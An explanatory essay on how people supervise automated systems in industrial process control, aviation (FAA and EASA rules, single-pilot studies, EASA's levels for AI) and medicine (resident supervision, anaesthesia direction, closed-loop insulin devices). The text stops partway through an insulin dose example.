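# Human supervision of machines in aviation, medicine and industrial safety, and what it teaches about AI

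## What do supervision, control and oversight mean?

A person who supervises a machine is in charge of a system that mostly runs itself. Pilots supervise autopilots, nurses supervise infusion pumps, and a few people in a control room can supervise a whole refinery. This work is studied in human factors, the field concerned with how people and equipment fit together. After the Second World War, the field concentrated on people as controllers, who read a dial and moved a lever. Computers changed the job because they can read the dial and move the lever, while the person sets the goal and judges whether the machine is reaching it. "Supervision", "control" and "oversight" are the usual words for what that person does, but different professions, and now the drafters of rules for artificial intelligence (AI), use them to mean different things.

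### An operator and a reactor

Consider a chemical reactor in which the reaction gives off heat (the numbers here are invented). The operator wants the contents at 80 °C and types that figure into a controller. A thermometer reports the temperature, and the controller adjusts a valve that lets in coolant. A very simple controller might follow this rule:

valve opening = 40% + 5% × (measured temperature − 80)

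A controller keeps a reactor at a target temperature of 80 °C, called the setpoint, by adjusting a coolant valve. At 80 °C the valve is 40% open. If the thermometer reads 83 °C, the controller opens the valve to 55%, the extra coolant removes heat, the reading falls and the valve begins to close again. The circuit from thermometer to controller to valve to reactor, and back to the thermometer, is a feedback loop, in which the result of each action becomes the information for the next. Engineers call such a loop closed. A valve that opened and shut on a timer, whatever the temperature, would be running open loop.

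Under manual control, an operator reads the reactor's thermometer and adjusts the valve by hand. Under automatic control, a controller keeps the reactor at a fixed target temperature, called the setpoint, with no one present. Supervisory control lies between the two. The operator chooses the setpoint and the controller holds it, while she watches, changes the setpoint when a batch runs hot, and takes over the valve if something goes wrong. Large plants arrange this kind of control in layers. IEEE's *Supervisory Control*, an overview from the engineers' professional body, describes a supervisory layer that gathers information from many lower-level controllers and sends them setpoints.

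The operator is still needed because the loop has only one thermometer and cannot detect when it fails. If the thermometer sticks at 80 °C, the rule above keeps giving 40%, however hot the reactor gets. The operator can see that the pressure is climbing, which makes no sense at a steady 80 °C, and can work out that the reading is false.

### Sheridan's supervisor

Much of this vocabulary comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, traces his ideas to space flight. People on the ground cannot steer a distant spacecraft moment by moment, because signals take minutes or hours to reach it. Sheridan's answer was to have people set the goals and an onboard computer work out the details.

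The term "supervisory control" is based on an analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, gives the term a strict sense and a broader one. In the strict sense, one or more operators set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through sensors and through devices that act on the process. The reactor fits this strict sense. In the broader sense, the computer need not close any loop. It may only condense many readings into one display, or expand a short command into a long series of valve movements without checking the result.

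The supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of system she has, since she sees and acts through the computer either way. The difference matters when something drifts, because a computer that closes the loop corrects the drift under a general authorisation, without needing her approval each time, while in the looser arrangement the drift continues until a person notices. Later writers do not always distinguish the two senses. The 1992 definition that Hawley and colleagues quote from Sheridan describes operators as "continually programming and receiving information from a computer" connected to the process, but does not require the computer to close the loop.

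In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan names six functions of a supervisor: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. For the reactor operator, planning means deciding what to make and at what temperature. Programming means giving the controller its instructions, here a single number. She then monitors the run. When the pressure climbs but the temperature reading stays at 80 °C, she diagnoses a stuck thermometer and intervenes by switching the valve to manual. Afterwards she learns from the fault by deciding to check the thermometer against a second one before every start-up.

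The 1984 report lists five steps, without a separate one for diagnosis, but it also describes their timing. The supervisor alternates between monitoring and small corrections at short intervals. Less often, she intervenes and then instructs the computer again. What she learns changes her plans over a longer period still. Sheridan and Hennessy count a small change of setpoint as part of monitoring and use "intervening" only for breaking into the automatic loop. They describe the supervisor's work as intermittent, and as more thinking than perception and movement. She therefore has little recent practice when she must handle by hand the cases the machine cannot, which is one of the difficulties that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation in 1983.

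The report's simplest example of supervisory control is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. Supervisory control can also divide a single function between person and machine. In the nuclear plants of the time, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards when conditions became extreme, and operators took the follow-up actions. Operators handled milder failures entirely by themselves. It is therefore hard to say whether a plant "is automated" without specifying the function, a problem that comes up again below with the levels of automation.

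### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about automation often describe a human as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete an action until a person acts or approves. If the reactor's computer proposes to dump a batch and waits for the operator to press a button, she is in the loop for that decision. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as the operator does when the controller trims the coolant. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it in time.

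"Out of the loop" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. Researchers also use the phrase for an operator who sits at the console with working controls but has lost track of what the system is doing. She is formally on the loop, but she could not step in usefully without first finding out what was going on.

She has lost situation awareness. Hawley and colleagues use the researcher Mica Endsley's definition, which has three parts: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future. At the reactor, perception is reading 80 °C on one display and a rising pressure on another. Comprehension is realising that the thermometer must be wrong. Projection is predicting that the pressure will reach its limit unless more coolant goes in. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* points out that each part depends on the one before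 it. An operator who never looked at the pressure display would therefore not realise that the thermometer was wrong.

Terms like "in the loop" are less exact than they look. In *Enough Fluff* (2022), William Kaliardos of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines the agency's own three terms. A human within the loop is always in direct control, a human on the loop actively monitors and can take full control, and a human over the loop monitors passively until the automation reports that some action is needed. Kaliardos asks where active monitoring ends and passive monitoring begins, and where an ordinary alarm belongs, since an alarm could occur in all three. Pilots already let automation fly the path and take more direct control when they need to, which fits more than one category. The terms are safest when they refer to one action at one moment, because the reactor operator can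 be in the loop for dumping a batch and on the loop for the coolant within the same minute.

### Ten levels and four stages

A person and a machine can share a task in many ways, though engineers once tended to treat each task as belonging to one or the other. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which came from research on remotely operated undersea vehicles, contains the best-known attempt to list these arrangements. Its ten levels run from level 1, where the person does everything without the computer's help, to level 10, where the computer does everything and ignores the person.

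The middle of the list is where it earns its keep. Suppose the reactor's computer calculates that the batch would be safer at 76 °C. In the wording that Hawley and colleagues adapt from Sheridan, the levels would work out as follows:

- At level 4 the computer suggests 76 °C, and the operator makes the change herself if she agrees.
- At level 5 the computer makes the change if she approves.
- At level 6 it allows her a limited time to veto, and then makes the change.
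- At level 7 it makes the change and then tells her.

Levels 5 and 6 may look almost alike on a screen, with the same message and perhaps the same two buttons. But if she is on the telephone and doesn't respond, the reactor stays at 80 °C at level 5 and moves to 76 °C at level 6. She is "in the loop" at level 5 and "on the loop" at level 6. The list doesn't show which level is safer, because that depends on whether a missed action or a wrong action does more harm.

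Some researchers also hoped that intermediate levels of automation would keep operators involved, improving their situation awareness and reducing the trouble they have when they fall out of the loop. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) takes up this idea in an experimental study of a dynamic control task.

A single ladder gives a whole task one level, even when its parts are automated to different degrees, and Sheridan helped to fix this. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level. In one reactor, computers might collect every reading and diagnose faults while a person makes every decision and turns every valve. In another, the operator might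 read the gauges, judge the situation and choose a shutdown sequence, which a computer then carries out. Both plants could well be placed on the same rung of the 1978 ladder, even though the first operator must be able to question a computer's diagnosis and the second must make the diagnosis herself.

### What the ladder leaves out

Even four stages are few for describing a real machine. Kaliardos shows this with cars. The engineering society SAE defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 for fully manual to 5 for fully automated. Kaliardos starts with three functions, which are controlling speed, steering and responding to hazards. Each has a normal mode and a fallback mode, may or may not include judging whether conditions suit it, and involves both deciding and acting. That makes 24 states (3 × 2 × 2 × 2), without counting whether a person or a machine handles each one. SAE gets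 six levels by selecting particular combinations. For example, level 1 automates speed or steering, and level 2 automates both. When the FAA approves an aircraft design, its specialists review potentially hundreds of functions one by one. They do not use automation categories, because the categories leave out details they need.

Some airlines began with rigid, numbered levels of automation for their pilots, according to an FAA working group quoted in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Several concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because a pilot can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the other features independently. Those carriers rewrote their policies so that pilots could choose whatever combination suited the situation.

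Another complaint is that the ladder describes how people and machines divide the work but not how they work together. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a paper from MIT's AgeLab, contrasts a "who does what" view of automation with a "how to work together" view. Knowing that the reactor's computer works at level 6 does not tell us whether the operator can see why it selected 76 °C, or whether it returns control of the valve smoothly or abruptly. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects that on a single ladder every step towards more automation is a step away from human control. Shneiderman (2020) puts the two on separate axes and argues that designers should aim high on both. An example would be a controller that holds the temperature unaided, shows what it is about to do and lets the operator halt it at any moment.

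Jamieson and Skraaning's more serious criticism is that the levels predict very little. Designers would like to know, for example, whether a higher level will leave operators less aware of the situation. A well-known pooled analysis of 18 experiments found regular effects of this kind, but only four of the 18 used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared those four with their own experiment, which used licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. The effect on routine performance was strongly negative in one study, strongly positive in another, and absent in the other three. In the nuclear experiment, situation awareness rose with the level of automation, the opposite of what designers usually fear. Five studies of very different work cannot establish that levels never matter, and the two researchers themselves doubt the ranking method, which they reused from the pooled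 analysis. But the results are reason enough to be wary of applying findings from students doing laboratory tasks to operators in a control room.

Defenders of the levels reply that the levels describe designs without recommending them. SAE calls its levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative", and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected. This reply answers some objections. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that one criticism the engineer David Kaber included in his review was that designers should not use some levels at all. That isn't a flaw in a descriptive list, which can include bad designs as well as good ones.

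It works less well for the four-stage model. Parasuraman and colleagues present that model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. This amounts to a recommendation, and it needs the predictive power that Jamieson and Skraaning failed to find. The levels remain useful for describing what happens when the operator of a particular function does not respond, but there is much less evidence for using them to choose a design.

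### Control and oversight

All these terms concern someone at the console. Other people also supervise a reactor, in the everyday sense of the word, but cannot operate its controls. A manager reads last week's logs, an inspector visits twice a year, and directors decide whether the plant should run at all.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, offer a way to distinguish these roles. They write about AI, where they doubt that meaningful supervision is always possible, but they take their definitions largely from control theory and management research. One of their sources is a 2017 review of what company boards do, in which Cullen and Brennan found writers using "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. Cullen and Brennan defined control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and oversight as watching over other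 people's activities without carrying them out.

Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight. They define control as technical and operational measures taken before or during operation to prevent a failure, such as a programmed temperature limit or an operator adjusting a valve. Oversight happens after the event or through policy and governance. Its purpose is to detect failures, correct them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one. Examples include accident reporting, legal liability and the right to appeal against an automated decision.

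Timing alone does not distinguish oversight from control. Manheim and Homewood class an audit as oversight even when it takes place before start-up. If the auditor finds that the reactor's relief valve is too small, someone with authority over the plant has to replace it, and that replacement is control. Manheim and Homewood conclude that oversight can prevent a failure only through control.

Their terms overlap somewhat. They also speak of "active oversight", in which a person monitors the system in real time and intervenes, and this is hard to distinguish from what Sheridan's supervisor does at the console. A simpler division is to use "control" when a person can still change the outcome and "oversight" when someone reviews the operation from outside. Five of Sheridan's six functions then count as control, since planning and programming come before the run, and monitoring, diagnosing and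 intervening come during it. The sixth, learning, resembles oversight because it involves reviewing a finished run, but the operator does the reviewing herself.

What counts as "from outside" depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood illustrate this with an automated factory line where a human inspector at the end passes or rejects each item. The same equipment, person and work can be described in two ways. If the boundary encloses only the machines, the line is a fully automated system, and the inspector stands outside it, overseeing its output and removing the failures. If the boundary also encloses the inspector, there is a single system with a human in the loop, and the inspector's decision is part of how it controls what leaves the factory.

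Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management, as long as it states plainly how the supervision works and what it is for. They insist that the choice matters, because it can affect how people run the system. Suppose the line turns out 1,000 items, 20 of them defective, and the inspector catches 18. With the narrow boundary, the line failed 20 times and oversight caught 18 of the failures. With the wide boundary, the system failed twice, both times because the inspector missed a defect. A customer cares about the two defective items that got through, but an engineer trying to improve the machines needs to know about all 20, as does anyone wondering what would happen if the inspector were tired.

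## When is a pilot in control of an automated aircraft?

US law puts one person in charge of an aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does. Section 91.3 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one.

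A captain who is responsible for a flight should also have the power to deviate from the rules in an emergency. If an engine catches fire, she has no time to ask a regulator for permission, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the outcome while binding her to rules meant for ordinary flights. Her power to deviate is control, in the sense set out above, and the report she writes afterwards is a form of oversight.

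The airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) extend this command to the crew, giving the captain full authority over the other crew members and their duties. This includes duties the captain holds no certificate to perform, so command does not depend on being the best person for each job. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight Operations* rules, the airline is responsible for operational control, and on the ground the captain and a dispatcher are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight.

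A captain can be in command without touching the controls. Suppose it is the first officer's turn to fly, the autopilot is on, and the captain is talking to air traffic control. The captain is in command, the first officer is controlling the aircraft, and the autopilot is moving the control surfaces. *Manipulation of controls*, a separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits who may handle the controls in flight and forbids the captain to let anyone else do so. The captain is therefore responsible for who flies as well as for the flight itself.

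### The pilot flying and the pilot monitoring

The FAA's non-binding guidance to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (Advisory Circular 120-123, 2022), makes one pilot at a time, the pilot flying, responsible for controlling the flight path. The flight path is the aircraft's course through the air and its energy, roughly its speed and height. The pilot flying may control it with any suitable mix of manual inputs and automation. A first officer who turns a knob to give the autopilot a new heading is controlling the aircraft just as much as one who banks it with the stick. The FAA adds in a footnote that the pilot flying is "always controlling the airplane", whether the automation is on or off.

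This is supervisory control, like that of the reactor operator who types in 80 °C, but the FAA does not treat it as a weaker kind of control. Its definition assigns a duty but cannot guarantee that anyone performs it well, so a first officer who has lost track of the descent is still, by definition, controlling it. The FAA therefore adds two requirements that a pilot can fail to meet: each pilot must be fully aware of the current and desired flight paths, and fully capable of flying the desired path by hand.

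To be in control, a pilot must know the aircraft's intended path as well as its current one. Suppose air traffic control clears the flight to descend to 11,000 feet and the first officer dials in 10,000 by mistake. The aircraft begins a normal descent, so nothing looks wrong from its movement, but a pilot who remembers the clearance can notice the error on the dial.

Catching mistakes is largely the job of the pilot monitoring. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot monitoring* rule requires any pilot who sits at the controls without flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual. The FAA expects that pilot to be ready and able to intervene at all times, including when equipment fails. It also wants airlines to protect the attention of the pilot flying by giving other tasks, such as messages to the company, to the pilot monitoring wherever possible. This makes sense for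 the pilot flying, but it leaves the pilot who is supposed to catch mistakes with the most distractions.

These roles do not depend on rank. In the Denver example, the captain is the pilot monitoring and would intervene by taking over from a junior colleague. When the captain is flying, the first officer has the same duty to intervene, even though the captain has final authority over the flight.

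The FAA wants pilots to be able to fly an entire trip without the automation, and it wants airlines to let them practise on ordinary flights, because flying skill fades with disuse. Pilots can still use some automation during manual flight. For example, a pilot might steer by hand while the autothrottle manages engine power and the flight director, a set of guidance cues on the main display, shows where to point the nose. The FAA advises airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying manually at night, and against monthly quotas of manual flying unless they have scientific evidence for the number. It prefers to leave the decision to fly manually to the captain, who can weigh the weather, the traffic and how tired the crew is.

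### Why the FAA stopped writing about automation

Many airlines had written policies that told pilots when to use automation and sometimes required them to prefer it to flying by hand. The FAA now advises airlines to write policies on flight path management instead, which treat automation as one tool among several. It says a policy dealing only with automation "can misplace the responsibility" for the flight path onto the equipment. A pilot who engages the right feature at the right time satisfies an automation policy even if the aircraft is heading for the wrong place, but does not satisfy a flight path policy.

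The same distinction applied to older aircraft. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), the large FAA and industry study behind much of the circular, describes how pilots navigated the Boeing 707 and 727. They tuned a radio to a ground station, set a bearing and let the autopilot follow it. If a pilot tuned the wrong station, the autopilot flew the aircraft the wrong way, and people called that a navigation error. Once these functions were combined in a tightly integrated computer system, people began to speak of "the automation" as a single thing, and of automation errors.

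The working group heard a more practical reason for the change in its interviews. Airlines had responded to earlier confusion over autopilot settings by training pilots to watch the settings and call out each change. Several airlines told the group that this training had gone too far and that pilots were neglecting the flight path to watch the settings. In 2013, the group recommended that airlines adopt flight path policies stressing that responsibility "remains with the pilots at all times". The FAA's circular repeated that statement almost word for word nine years later.

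### What the 2013 study found

The working group brought together regulators, manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and academic researchers to update an FAA report from 1996. They reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 incident reports that pilots and controllers had filed voluntarily. They also interviewed eleven airlines, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

Their most unusual material came from Line Operations Safety Audits of 9,155 ordinary airline flights. In these audits, trained observers ride along and record the difficulties that arise, the mistakes the crew make and how the crew deal with both. Accident files cover only flights that went wrong, whereas the audits also show how often crews meet the same difficulties and land safely, though crews may well be more careful than usual with an observer on board.

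On these flights, trouble of some kind was routine:

- Crews completed only one flight in ten as they had originally planned it and entered it into the flight computer.
- Adverse weather was a threat on almost 60% of flights, though the category runs from icing and turbulence to poor visibility and does not separate mild cases from severe ones.
- Aircraft malfunctions were a threat on 20% of flights.

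The group's first finding was that pilots frequently absorb risks of this kind and that the aviation system "is designed to rely on that mitigation". For example, some of the holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong, and the system relies on pilots to check them against a chart. Regulators also sometimes accept less precise equipment because they assume the crew will compensate for it. For instance, a crew may check the aircraft's position on a map before take-off because the computer does not update it automatically at the runway. In effect, the regulator approves the equipment and the pilot together. Such an approval is sound only if the regulator is right about what pilots will do, and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed that these assumptions can be wrong.

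The group also complained that hardly anyone collects data on pilots' successes. Investigators write hundreds of pages when a crew fails, but no one records it when a crew notices a bad holding pattern and corrects it. Someone using only accident files to judge whether aircraft still need pilots would therefore see the errors pilots make but miss most of the ones they correct.

The study also found that pilots had been overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter of the accidents, and that some had been reluctant to intervene. In more than half, investigators described the pilots as out of the control loop and unprepared to take over. Some pilots said they trusted the automation more than their own hand flying, which they seldom had the chance to practise. A quarter of the 26 accidents is only six or seven, and the group had selected accidents that involved flight path systems, so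 the figures do not describe accidents in general.

Confusion about modes was the other persistent problem. An autopilot has many modes, each with a different target. In vertical speed mode, it holds the rate of climb the pilot has selected. High up, where the engines produce less thrust, the aircraft may not have the power to sustain that rate, and the autopilot then keeps climbing by raising the nose and letting the speed fall. The working group cites the 2004 crash of Pinnacle Airlines Flight 3701, in which the crew used this mode to climb to 41,000 feet and arrived dangerously short of energy, even though the autopilot had worked as commanded. A mode change can also surprise pilots when they did not directly command it, as when the computer cannot hold the planned descent path and switches to holding a speed.

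Mode selection errors played a part in seven of the 26 accidents (27%). The group also read more than 2,200 observers' accounts, from the audits, of flights on which the crew had used automation notably well or badly. Crews who called out and cross-checked their modes correctly still sometimes became confused. Those who avoided confusion had usually worked out and discussed what a mode would do before they selected it. This supports the shift in focus from automation to flight path, since a pilot can read a mode aloud without knowing where it will take the aircraft.

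The audits are less reassuring about the pilot monitoring, finding that crews often skipped or shortened their cross-checks. This rarely did harm because the data were nearly always right. One airline called the result a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train pilots to be more suspicious.

Intervening can also go wrong. Of the approaches that were not properly stabilised, for instance because the aircraft was too fast, 97% ended in a safe landing. In the other 3%, the crew broke off and climbed away, a manoeuvre called a go-around, and 98% of those go-arounds exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. This doesn't show that landing was safer, because exceeding a flap speed is much less serious than running off a runway. But pilots seldom perform a go-around with all engines working, and several said they found it very challenging.

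### Can one pilot do it alone?

Both the FAA's circular and the working group's findings assume there are two pilots. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one of them sleep during the cruise. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined whether this could be as safe as today's two-pilot flying. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the study from the Dutch and German aerospace centres.

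The idea extends an existing exception. European guidance lets a pilot take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly, while the other pilot flies. In the version Rutten and colleagues simulated, one pilot would be alone for 150 minutes, including the time the other needs to wake and be briefed. The researchers examined about 25 scenarios, from a routine radio call to a fire, and asked what a flight would lose without the second pilot. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two experiments in airliner simulators.

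With only one pilot in the cockpit, the first thing lost would be a colleague to notice that the pilot is ill. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could do as well across the whole range of symptoms, which includes sweating, drooping eyelids and decisions that make no sense. Software could check for illogical commands, but a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time in cruise. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that might be 14 minutes too late, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

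Drowsiness is a more common danger than sudden illness. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

The resting pilot is also a poor backup. People can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. The manufacturers' procedure would keep the woken pilot away from the controls and from decisions until this passes, but most pilots in one experiment had difficulty following such a rule, and several called it unrealistic. In an emergency, a captain would probably not sit by for half an hour while the first officer dealt with it. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot must wake, understand what has happened and put on a mask in that time.

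A second pilot also cross-checks decisions. In a simulated medical emergency, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the error was found only when the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. This is a single case, but Rutten and colleagues could not identify any technology or procedure that would replace the second pilot's check in all situations. Toilet breaks are a problem too, because the pilot flying must stay strapped in and healthy pilots go on average a little more than two hours between visits.

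Some results were bad for the proposal, but crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not it followed an interrupted rest. This hardly tested the worst case, because the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiment also had few participants.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that single-pilot cruise is dangerous. Manufacturers argue that the cockpit is already highly automated and that new systems and procedures can make up for the missing pilot. They plan equipment to detect incapacitation, and the pilot flying would end the solo period whenever the workload grew too high. But the manufacturers did not give details of those systems to the researchers, who therefore could not assess how well they would work, so EASA limits the conclusion to "the current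 cockpit design".

Pilot unions, including the US Air Line Pilots Association and the European Cockpit Association, oppose the change. They argue that a second pilot on the flight deck is a vital safeguard and that the motive for removing one is money. The findings on cross-checking and incapacitation support their first point, at least for present aircraft. The study's evidence on the second is less clear. Rutten and colleagues describe the aim as reducing the number of pilots on long-haul flights, but they expect no savings unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign of that.

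The dispute is largely about who should bear the burden of proof. The working group's audits suggest that manufacturers should, because so much of a second pilot's contribution goes unrecorded that the effect of losing it would be easy to underestimate. EASA largely agrees. It will focus on developing a "smart cockpit", with aids that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, and will use it first in ordinary two-pilot flights. EASA might consider flights with fewer pilots only if the equipment proves its benefit there.

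### EASA's levels for AI

EASA is also preparing for AI in aviation more generally. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) ranks AI systems in four levels by how much they leave to the person.

| Level | EASA's name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | The AI gathers and analyses information that feeds into no decision |
| 1 | Augmentation and assistance | The AI helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
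| 2 | Cooperation or collaboration | The AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Advanced automation | The AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

"Oversight" at level 2 includes stepping in during the flight, so it covers what the previous section called control. A pilot supervising a level 2 system could still be the pilot flying in the FAA's sense, as long as she knew the current and desired flight paths and could take over by hand. EASA similarly warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It asks for a workable role with training, alerts and a means of overriding the system and recovering from its failures.

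At EASA's level 3, the FAA's definition has nobody to apply to. EASA published guidance on levels 1 and 2 in 2024, and on 3 June 2026 it released a draft, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, that extends to level 3. The draft covers operations in which the human is "either remotely present, or not present". A remote supervisor might still give commands, but could not take over the controls if the link failed. With no human present, nobody can know the desired path or break a rule in an emergency. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants, among other things, who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but it does not answer the question itself.

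The concept papers are guidance, and binding rules are coming more slowly. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It responds to the European Union's AI Act and covers only levels 1 and 2, as Unmanned Airspace reported. A second proposal is meant to adapt the specifications to particular fields, such as flight operations and air traffic management. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. EASA had not published its responses when its rulemaking manager for AI was due to give an update that September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Consultation on the level 3 draft had ended only in August, and EASA had adopted neither that draft nor NPA 2025-07.

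## What does medicine mean by supervision?

In medicine, "supervision" usually means overseeing people, such as a junior doctor who is learning by treating real patients. Like the pilot monitoring, the senior doctor has to let the junior one do the work while staying able to step in. Hospitals now also use machines that adjust doses, recommend treatments and read scans, and regulators have had to work out what supervising them should involve.

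### Three levels for trainee doctors

After medical school, US doctors spend several years as residents, treating patients while they train in a specialty. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits the training programmes. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) defines three levels of supervision:

- Under direct supervision, the supervising physician is in the room for the key parts of the encounter, or follows it live over a telecommunications link.
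- Under indirect supervision, she is not watching or listening, but she is immediately available to give guidance and can come to supervise directly.
- Under "oversight", she reviews the case and gives feedback after the resident has treated the patient.

Suppose a resident has to put a drain into a patient's chest. Under direct supervision, the senior doctor stands beside him and can stop him. Under oversight, she reads his notes the next morning, too late to change this procedure, though her review may improve his next one. ACGME's "oversight" is therefore close to what Manheim and Homewood mean by the word. Indirect supervision is harder to classify, because the senior doctor can still change the outcome, but only if the resident calls her.

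ACGME deals with this partly by giving residents duties of their own. Each programme must list the events that require residents to contact a supervisor, and residents must know the limits of their authority. First-year residents must start under direct supervision. Later they earn "conditional independence", which ACGME defines as "graded, progressive responsibility for patient care with defined oversight". The weakness is that inexperienced doctors may not recognise when they should call.

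The level of supervision also depends on how ill the patient is and how complicated the case is, so a resident who can place a drain alone in one patient might need someone beside him for a sicker one. Teachers must work with a resident long enough to judge what he can do. A fully qualified attending physician remains ultimately responsible for the patient. ACGME published proposed changes to the requirements for comment in September 2026, but the three levels above are the current ones.

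### Independence one task at a time

A resident's year of training is a crude guide to his ability, since he may be excellent at managing asthma and poor at placing drains. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors should grant independence separately for each task they can entrust in full, such as treating an asthma attack or handing over patients at the end of a shift. He called these tasks entrustable professional activities.

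In the usual scheme, a trainee moves through five levels for each activity. He first only watches, then does the task under direct supervision, then under indirect supervision, then unsupervised, and finally supervises others. His supervisors decide when to move him up, using evidence such as procedures they have watched, discussions of his cases and reports from colleagues. The FAA also reviews aircraft designs piece by piece.

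When a supervisor entrusts a task to a trainee, she is predicting how he will handle the next patient when she isn't there. A test of his skill shows only how he performed on the cases in the test, so she also has to consider whether he is honest about his mistakes and asks for help in time. A brilliant resident who hides his errors may deserve less independence than an average one who reports them.

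### How many patients can one doctor direct?

Anaesthesia has a more rigid arrangement, which comes from a payment rule. An American anaesthesiologist often directs several nurse anaesthetists or residents who are working in different operating theatres at the same time. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays for this "medical direction" only if she has no more than four cases at once and does certain things for every patient. Pocket Law's *Conditions for payment* reproduces the opening of the rule, and Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, a guide from a company that processes Medicare claims, covers the rest. The doctor must:

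1. examine and evaluate the patient beforehand;
2. prescribe the anaesthesia plan;
3. take part personally in the most demanding stages, including putting the patient under and waking them where these apply;
4. ensure that a qualified person carries out any procedure she does not perform herself;
5. monitor the anaesthetic frequently;
6. stay physically present and available for emergencies; and
7. provide any care the patient needs afterwards.

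For Medicare, a doctor who has more than four cases and does not perform all seven steps is providing "medical supervision", which Noridian ranks as a lower level of involvement than medical direction.

The risk that two or more patients will need the anaesthesiologist at once rises faster than the number of patients she supervises. Suppose each patient needs her in person 10% of the time, at unpredictable moments (the figure is invented). With two patients, both need her at once 1% of the time. With four, at least two need her at once about 5% of the time, and with six, about 11%. The risk rises this quickly because each added patient could need her at the same time as any of the others. She can reduce the risk by staggering the start of operations, but emergencies can still coincide.

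Under older Medicare manual text on the American Society of Anesthesiologists' website, she receives half as much for each case she directs as she would for doing it alone. Directing four similar cases at once would therefore earn her twice the fee for doing one alone. In return, the seven steps limit how far she can divide her attention. But these are conditions for payment, and the limit of four is the same whether she is directing an experienced nurse anaesthetist or an inexperienced resident. ACGME's levels, by contrast, depend on the ability of the person she supervises.

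### Machines that adjust the dose

A closed-loop medical device regulates something in a patient's body, much as an industrial control system regulates a reactor. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes three parts of such a device. A sensor measures something in the body, a control algorithm calculates a dose from the measurement, and an actuator, such as a pump, delivers it. Examples include ventilators that adjust a patient's oxygen and machines that adjust an anaesthetic according to brain activity.

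Automated insulin delivery for diabetes is the example that patients are most likely to meet at home. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, and the controller adjusts the flow of insulin to bring glucose towards a target. Depending on the device, a clinician or the patient sets the target, and on most systems the patient also enters meals. The patient therefore supervises a machine that is controlling their own body, and remains its supervisor while asleep.

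Insulin also acts slowly, which makes the controller's task harder than it looks. Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL, the sensor reads 180, and one unit of insulin eventually lowers this patient's glucose by 50 (again, invented numbers). The correction is:

(180 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.4 units

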